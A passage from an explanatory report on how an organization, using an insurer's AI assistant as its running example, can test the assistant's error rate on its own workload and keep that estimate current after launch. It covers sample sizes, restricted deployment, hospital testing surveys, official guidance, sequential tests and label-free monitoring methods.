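| 800 | 66 | over 99% | 51% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 140 | over 99% | 76% | 5% |

The insurer's assistant, with its true rate of 8.3%, deserves to pass but would fail a test of 200 answers 78% of the time. The number of labels needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

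n = ((1.645 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.84 × √(e(1 − e))) / (t − e))²

where t is the tolerance and e the true error rate. With a tolerance of 10%, this gives about 180 labels for a true rate of 5%, 560 for 7%, 1,800 for 8.3% and 5,400 for 9%. The cost of testing therefore depends mostly on how close the system is to the limit, which the insurer can guess from its development set.

Reducing either risk takes more labels. For the insurer's assistant, raising the chance of passing from 80% to 90% takes about 2,500 labels instead of 1,800. Reducing the risk of accepting a bad system from 5% to 1%, with the chance of passing still at 80%, takes about 3,000.

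Collecting this many labels would cost the insurer little compared with a wrong decision. If it accepted an assistant with a 12% error rate and the same pattern of errors, it would lose about $1 per query, or $120,000 a year. If it rejected its actual assistant, it would forgo about $100,000 a year. At five minutes per answer, 1,800 labels take 150 hours of expert time. With enough verdicts from Judge A, the insurer would need only about 1,100 labels.

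An insurer that cared only about average profit could reasonably object to the rule as too strict. After finding 16 errors in 200, it would expect to make money with the assistant, because its best estimate of the error rate is below the break-even rate. The rule makes more sense when customers bear much of the harm or when the decision would be hard to undo.

### Relying on the assistant for part of the work

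The insurer can use the assistant for only some queries. If it sends queries about disputed exclusions to staff, the assistant handles the remaining 85% of traffic with an error rate of 4.5%.

Restricting the assistant makes the test much easier to pass. The break-even rate for the remaining queries is still about 10%, but a test on 200 of them would have a 93% chance of passing, compared with 22% for the whole workload. For example, 9 errors in 200 would give an upper bound of 7.6%, which is below the break-even rate.

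It also saves more money. The assistant loses $4.50 on each disputed exclusion, because its errors there cost more than the staff time it saves. Without them, the insurer's gain rises from about $0.85 to $1.52 per query received. Customers also get fewer wrong answers:

| Who answers | Wrong answers per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Assistant answers everything | 83 |
| Staff answer everything | 71 |
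| Staff answer disputed exclusions, assistant answers the rest | 68 |

These figures assume that the insurer can recognize a disputed exclusion when it arrives. If its sorting software missed a fifth of them, the assistant would also answer 30 disputed exclusions per 1,000 queries and get about 9 wrong, raising its error rate to 5.3%. The missed queries might also be harder than average. The insurer should therefore test the assistant on the queries that the software sends to it.

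The organization should also choose the restriction using its development set. If it removed groups because they had many errors in the final test results, the error rate on the remaining cases would look too low, because some of those groups would have had many errors by chance.

### How many hospitals test locally

The best figures on local testing come from a national survey of American hospitals. The 2023 figure of 61% and the 2024 figure of 82% measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence of a rapid increase in hospitals testing predictive models for accuracy on their own data.

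The question was the same in both years. It asked what share of a hospital's predictive models someone had evaluated for accuracy "using data from your hospital or health system", with answers ranging from "all" to "none". Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these results for hospitals that used such models:

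| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The 82% includes hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The 61% comes from an earlier analysis of the 2023 survey, which MedTech Dive reported together with 44% for bias. It almost certainly includes only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, because it is close to the 63% in the table and the bias figures match exactly. On a consistent measure, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose by 8 points, while the share that did any testing hardly changed.

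Even 71% may be too high. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports 65.6%, based on the same 2024 survey but a somewhat broader group of hospitals. About a third of those hospitals did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch. Hospitals may also have overstated their testing because of public concern about biased algorithms, according to MedTech Dive.

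The survey doesn't show how good the tests were. A hospital could answer "all" after checking 30 patients per model, or because another hospital in its group had done the testing. The results for Epic's sepsis model show how much accuracy can differ even between well-equipped hospitals.

Hospitals with fewer resources test their AI models less. In 2024, 76% of hospitals belonging to a larger system tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons for skipping testing, including cost, a lack of technical skills and a belief that it isn't required.

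Hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% used it in 2025. Use of tools built into the patient record system, the only kind covered by the 2024 figure, rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. About a third of hospitals had a chatbot for patients, the closest equivalent to the insurer's assistant. The study covers adoption but not local testing, so it cannot show whether testing kept up.

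### What official guidance asks of a deployer

Official guidance covers parts of the insurer's task, but most of it is voluntary and some is unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft for technical staff at AI developers, outside evaluators and organizations that deploy AI systems. It explains how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests. Such tests can help an organization with little time or expertise, but NIST says they cannot meet every evaluation objective. An insurer could follow the draft and still measure accuracy on questions that don't come from its own workload.

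NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework, AI 200-2, is closer to what the insurer needs because its four-stage method starts from an organization's own objectives. Comments closed in March 2026 for AI 800-2 and in October for AI 200-2, and both still appear to be drafts.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives more specific advice on method. The network brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It published the document in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance of this kind. It asks evaluators to:

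- check a judge model against human verdicts on a representative sample
- calculate how many test items they need
- report the uncertainty of their results

The network wrote this guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results, which are the insurer's main problems. Its rule of thumb of keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test also needs care, because an insurer with 1,000 labeled queries would have only 200 to 300 for that test. According to a footnote, the absolute size of each set usually matters more than its share of the data.

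Of these sources, Singapore AISI gives the most useful advice on setting a threshold. It covers unacceptable failures and comparisons with people, but gives no statistical rule for deciding whether a system has passed. It also asks for test cases that reflect the system's actual purpose and users.

Legal duties have often fallen on the companies that supply AI. A US federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required health IT companies to tell customers how they had validated their decision support tools. The rule helps hospitals judge a tool but doesn't require them to test it on their own patients. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers who reported the 61% figure also pointed out that federal regulation didn't cover models hospitals develop themselves. About half of the hospitals using predictive AI had such models in 2024.

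Accreditation may create more pressure. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026. The certification's standards cover monitoring and validating safety performance. Rules for insurers differ from those for hospitals and vary by country, so the insurer needs to ask its own regulator what testing it expects.

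### Small organizations

Small organizations may be unable to do local testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) argues strongly for it in healthcare but acknowledges that it takes money, expertise and enough cases. Hospitals with the least of these often serve the patients whom a bad system would harm most.

The required sample hardly depends on the size of the workload, which makes the problem worse. A small insurance broker with 6,000 queries a year would need about as many labels as the insurer with 120,000, so testing would cost it 20 times as much per query.

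Similar organizations can share the work of local testing. Bielick and colleagues suggest public support for testing, ready-made local testing tools from vendors, and hospital networks that pool their validation data. Governments have started some shared programs, though these don't necessarily test a system on each user's own work. The first phase of a new US program covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

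Pooled data gives an average, and a single organization's error rate may be far from it. Suppose the average error rate across many brokers is 8.3%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. Another broker's rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 14%. If that broker labels 50 of its own answers, its estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points. Combining those labels with the pooled data lowers the standard error to about 2.4 points, roughly what 130 of its own labels would give. Sharing data can therefore greatly reduce the amount of local testing, provided the brokers are similar.

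The other reply is to test less and restrict the system more. With 50 labels and a tolerance of 10%, the acceptance rule allows only one error. The chance of passing depends on what the broker wants the assistant to do. With the insurer's error rates, it would be:

| Assistant's task | True error rate | Chance of passing with 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 8.3% | 7% |
| Everything except disputed exclusions | 4.5% | 34% |
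| Routine coverage questions only | 2% | 74% |

Fifty labels take about four hours. If the assistant passes, a broker that cannot label more could use it for routine questions and leave the rest to people. Bielick and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals could use AI for common, well-tested cases and rely on human judgment for rare ones. They also question whether an organization that lacks the resources to test a system safely should use it at all. That seems right for a tool that influences medical treatment, but too strict for one that drafts replies that staff read in full before sending.

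## Keeping the estimate current after launch

The insurer's measured error rate describes one version of its assistant on one period's queries. It goes out of date when customers start asking different things, when the vendor changes the model, or when the insurer changes its own prompts or documents.

### How an estimate goes stale

Changes in the workload are the easiest to watch because the insurer's software already sorts every query into one of the three strata. When the strata's shares of the workload change, the insurer can reweight the error rates it has already measured, without new labels. Reweighting doesn't account for changes within a stratum, such as storm claims with unusual damage.

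Vendor changes are harder to see. A vendor can replace the model's weights or change the filters, hidden instructions or routing around the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine vendors disclose such changes. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine vendors offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. Most kept a log of launches and prices, but fewer than half documented changes in the behavior of existing models. The insurer should therefore request the model by a versioned name, although this only postpones the problem because vendors retire old versions.

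A versioned name doesn't guarantee constant behavior either. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from August 5 to September 4, 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found three infrastructure faults, one of which sent requests to the wrong servers, and that users noticed the problems before Anthropic's internal checks caught them.

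An organization can do similar damage with its own edits. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the product, while the underlying model stayed the same. One was an April 16 revision of the system prompt to make answers shorter. According to Claw Times, several weeks of internal testing had suggested the revision was safe, but tests after the release showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic reversed it four days later. If a similar edit added 3 points to the insurer's error rate, the rate would be 11.3%, above its 10% tolerance.

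New policy documents can change the right answers as well as the assistant's answers, so the insurer has to update its reference answers before it reuses old test queries. If it switches to a new judge model, it needs new labels to measure that judge's mistakes.

An organization can detect some vendor changes very cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider. They requested one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and looked for unusually large jumps. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

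At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. It works only on endpoints that return probabilities, as 23% did on one large marketplace. An alarm can't show whether answers got better or worse, since new hardware can also shift the probabilities, but it gives the insurer a reason to retest.

### Retesting on the same queries

After an update, the insurer can run the old and new versions on the same 200 queries. Suppose its experts grade the answers as follows:

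| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 178 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 2 |

The new version fixes 14 answers and breaks 6, so the error rate falls from 8% to 4%. Only the 20 queries whose verdict changed carry information about the difference. If the versions were equally good, each of these queries would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would be about 12% (the exact form of McNemar's test). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the 4-point gain is not statistically significant. A split of 15 to 5 would have lowered the chance to 4%. With 400 queries and the same proportions, there would be 28 fixes and 12 breaks, and the chance would be 1.7%.

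Some of the 20 changes may have nothing to do with the update. If there are 10% of queries that the assistant gets wrong half the time, as in the earlier example of repeated runs, then running the same version twice on 200 queries would change about 10 verdicts. The insurer can check this by running the old version again.

If the vendor is about to retire the old version, the insurer may only need to show that the new one meets the tolerance, not that it is better. With 8 errors in 200 queries, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the new version's error rate is 7.0%, so it passes, provided the queries still resemble current traffic. Someone should still read the six answers that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, because six new errors about appeal rights would matter more than fourteen corrected form names.

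The same queries can serve for several vendor updates, as long as nobody has adjusted the assistant to them.

When the old and new versions of a system give the same answer to a query, nobody needs to label it, because it can't affect the difference between their error rates. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this fact in a method called DISCERN. If the two versions disagree on 2% of queries, their error rates can differ by at most 2 points. An organization that accepts an increase of up to 3 points could then approve the update without labels, provided that the 2% estimate plus its margin of sampling error doesn't exceed 3%. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. Updates that did need labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the queries to label were chosen at random.

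This method would suit the insurer's claim calculations. Suppose the insurer runs both versions on 2,000 claims and they give different payments for 100. Experts then need to work out the right payment for only those 100. If the new version is right on 60, the old one on 30 and neither on 10, the error rate has fallen by 30/2,000, or 1.5 percentage points, and a split that uneven would rarely occur by chance. The method saves much less expert work on disputed exclusions, where two versions will almost never write the same reply. Balachandran's guarantees also don't cover free text graded by a judge model.

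### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

Between updates, the insurer can grade a small random sample every week, such as 50 answers. But each 95% interval it calculates has a 5% chance of missing the true error rate. Suppose the true rate stays at 8.3% all year, and the insurer raises an alarm whenever its interval excludes 8.3%. If it calculates a separate interval from each week's 50 labels, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is about 93%. If it pools all the labels so far and recalculates every week, the chance is still about one in three.

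Sequential tests stay valid however often someone looks, and one way to build them is as a betting game. Suppose the insurer wants an alarm if its error rate rises above 10%. It starts with an imaginary stake of $1, multiplies it by 1.5 for every wrong answer and by 0.944 for every right one. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the stake stays the same on average:

0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1

At lower error rates, the stake shrinks on average. A stake that cannot become negative and is not expected to grow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The insurer can therefore check after every label and raise the alarm when the stake reaches $20. If the true error rate is 15%, reaching $20 takes about 245 labels, or five weeks.

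Smaller increases take much longer to detect. At a true rate of 12%, these multipliers would usually lose money. Gentler ones, 1.2 and 0.978, would need about 1,400 labels, or more than half a year, to detect the increase. After months at 8.3%, the stake will also have shrunk to almost nothing, so it can't recover quickly when the rate rises. The insurer could restart the stake at $1 every quarter and sound the alarm at $80 instead of $20, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year.

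A sequential interval, also called a confidence sequence, contains all the error rates that such a test has not yet rejected. A standard version for large samples has the half-width

σ × √((n + a)/n² × ln((n + a)/(0.0025a)))

where n is the number of labels so far, σ is the standard deviation of a single verdict (0.276 at an error rate of 8.3%), and a is a constant chosen in advance. With a set to 114, which suits samples of about 1,000, the half-widths in percentage points are:

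| Labels so far | Ordinary 95% interval | Sequential 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±3.8 | ±6.5 |
| 1,000 | ±1.7 | ±2.6 |
| 2,600 (one year) | ±1.1 | ±1.7 |

The sequential interval is 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide because it has to allow for checks every week. Both kinds of interval estimate the average rate over the whole period, so older labels dilute a recent rise. The insurer should start a new interval after each known update.

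### Choosing labels for an update decision

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, November 2026) presents SOLD, a method that combines this kind of betting with a judge model. SOLD classifies an update as improving accuracy by more than a set tolerance, worsening it by more than that, or doing neither. The chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%, no matter when labeling stops.

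Each query has an outcome of 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. SOLD works as follows:

1. The judge model looks at every query and gives a probability for each of the three outcomes. These probabilities imply a predicted outcome for each query.
2. SOLD picks one query at random, with a higher chance for some queries than others, and a person labels it.
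3. It estimates the change in accuracy as the average prediction plus a correction, which is the labeled outcome minus its prediction, divided by that query's relative chance of selection.
4. Four betting tests use the estimate to update their stakes. Two test for an improvement or a decline, and the other two must both succeed to show that the change is within the tolerance.
5. SOLD recalculates the selection chances and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches a decision.

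SOLD's main innovation is how it sets each query's chance of selection. Neyman allocation, which works well for a fixed number of labels, rarely selects queries on which the judge is nearly certain. Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right. Its prediction is then close to 1, but the true outcome could be −1. Because the correction divides by the small chance of selection, one such surprise would produce a huge negative estimate and could wipe out the stake. Every bet therefore has to be tiny, even if no surprise occurs. When testing for an improvement, SOLD avoids this by giving each query a minimum chance of selection proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

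The table shows how many labels other methods needed for each label that SOLD used. Each simulation had 3,000 queries. Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge in the tests on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark of academic multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, corrected with the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Random selection, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| DISCERN | 2.88 | 6.65 |
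| Neyman allocation with the judge | 6.49 | 9.47 |

On EVOUNA, a collection of human-graded answers from question-answering systems, random selection without a judge took 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD. No method made a wrong decision in any of these tests on real data.

Most of the saving over random labels comes from the judge's corrections, and the choice of queries adds less. An insurer that finds SOLD too complicated could label random queries, apply the judge's corrections, and use the same stopping rule. It would probably need roughly 15% to 35% more labels than with SOLD.

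SOLD did worse when the judge's probabilities were wrong. With a severely overconfident judge, it needed almost twice as many labels as a variant that readjusted the probabilities as labels came in. It needed 2.4 times as many when the judge favored the old version and every query had to be checked. But an older method needed 12% fewer labels in total than the readjusting variant when the judge was confidently wrong on 5% of the queries whose outcome was not 0 and every query had to be checked.

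Choosing which queries to label helps little when the true change is close to the tolerance. In simulations where the two were equal, most runs needed labels for every query on which the versions could differ. A 7-point gain with a 5-point tolerance took up to 1,535 labels on average when all 3,000 replies were free text, as the insurer's mostly are. The result applies only to the queries in the pool, so the insurer still has to draw them at random from recent traffic. An organization that tests many updates needs a further correction, because the 5% risk on each one accumulates.

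### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from signals that a system already produces. The simplest method averages the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to each of its answers. If the average is 92%, the estimated error rate is 8%. This works only if confidence matches accuracy, which often stops being true when the inputs change.

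Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs labels only once. For the insurer it would work like this:

1. Take 400 labeled answers from the launch test, of which 32 (8%) are wrong.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 8% of those answers fall below. Suppose it is 0.62. The answers below it don't have to be the wrong ones, as long as their number matches.
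3. Each month, count the share of new answers below 0.62. If it is 12%, the estimated error rate is 12%.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on models that sort images or texts into categories. These are its average errors in percentage points, using a confidence score based on all the categories' probabilities, next to those of plain average confidence:

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
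| ImageNet photos, collected again | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |

ATC was better on every row, but its average error of 11.4 points on new subgroups is too large for an insurer trying to tell an 8% error rate from 12%. New subgroups are also a likely reason for the assistant's error rate to change, for example when the insurer launches a new policy. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, point out that a model can be confident while putting nearly everything into a few categories, so they also measure how widely its answers spread over the categories. Such a measure would change if the assistant began telling almost every customer "not covered", even if its confidence stayed high.

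Agreement between answers is another possible signal. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) used agreement between repeated answers from the same model. This agreement tended to rise with accuracy across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but it isn't a probability of being right, since a model can make the same mistake every time. A second model can help only where its mistakes differ. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared image classifiers' outputs with a reference that combined those outputs with a more general model's. The resulting estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, barely better than the best earlier method's 6.7. Li, Zhao and colleagues also warn that agreement can rise while answers are consistently wrong.

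### Entropy traces

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, adapt the idea to language models that write out their answers. At each token, many providers can return the probabilities of the 20 likeliest choices. From these the method calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and higher when several are plausible. The method then has three steps:

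1. Summarize each answer's sequence of entropies in a few numbers, such as the average, the maximum, the spread and the total.
2. Train a small classifier on labeled answers to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right.
3. Average the predicted probabilities over a group of new answers to estimate the group's accuracy.

The researchers tested nine small and medium-sized models on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. They trained the classifier on two sets, one easy and one very hard, and estimated accuracy on the other eight. The average error in these estimates ranged from 3 points for the best model to 15 for the worst. Training on two sets of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points. The classifier's added complexity didn't clearly help, because ATC applied to the maximum entropy did as well with the easy and hard pair and better across all training sets.

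For open-ended requests, the researchers trained the classifier to predict a judge model's scores and tested it on 11 categories of real user requests. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated strongly with the judge's category scores (0.79 to 0.91). For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. A model that did well on the science questions did not necessarily do well here. The researchers could not explain what separates the four from the rest, so the insurer would need labels to find out which group its own model is in.

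They also recommend retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes, because a new prompt or answer format can alter the entropies without affecting accuracy. This seriously limits the classifier's use for monitoring, because the insurer could no longer rely on the old one after a prompt edit or an unannounced vendor update, when a warning would be most useful.

### Why unlabeled data are not enough

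Any method that estimates a system's accuracy on new data without labels for that data must assume something about how the data has shifted. Garg and colleagues prove that labeled old data and unlabeled new data determine the accuracy only if such an assumption also determines the right answers in the new data.

Suppose a court rules that a standard flooding exclusion does not apply to blocked drains. The next day, customers ask the same questions as before, and the assistant finds the same documents and gives the same answers with the same confidence and entropy. If 5% of queries concern blocked drains, and the assistant's answers to all of them were right before the ruling and are wrong after it, the error rate has risen by 5 points. Any method that uses only queries and outputs gives the same estimate before and after the ruling, so it must be wrong by at least 2.5 points at one of those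 times.

Knowing that the right answers haven't changed in this way may still not be enough. Suppose a tool flags every claim that looks suspicious. In the original data, 10% of claims are fraudulent, and the tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 18% of all claims, half of them correctly, and its error rate is 10%. A year later it flags 34%. There are at least two explanations:

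| | More claims look suspicious, but the same share of them is fraudulent | More fraud, but fraudulent and honest claims look the same as before |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims that are fraudulent | 17.8% | 30% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 79% |
| Error rate | 17.8% | 10% |

The first case is covariate shift and the second is prevalence shift. The unlabeled data are identical in both, so no method that uses only those data can be right about both. But if investigators check 30 of the flagged claims, they should find about 15 frauds under covariate shift and 24 under prevalence shift, which is usually enough to tell the two apart.

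Signals that don't require labels are best used to decide when and where to label more. If the share of low-confidence answers rises from 8% to 12%, the insurer should label a new random sample, with extra labels for the kinds of query where the share rose. It should keep grading its 50 random answers a week even when every signal is steady, because the court's ruling would not have changed any of them.
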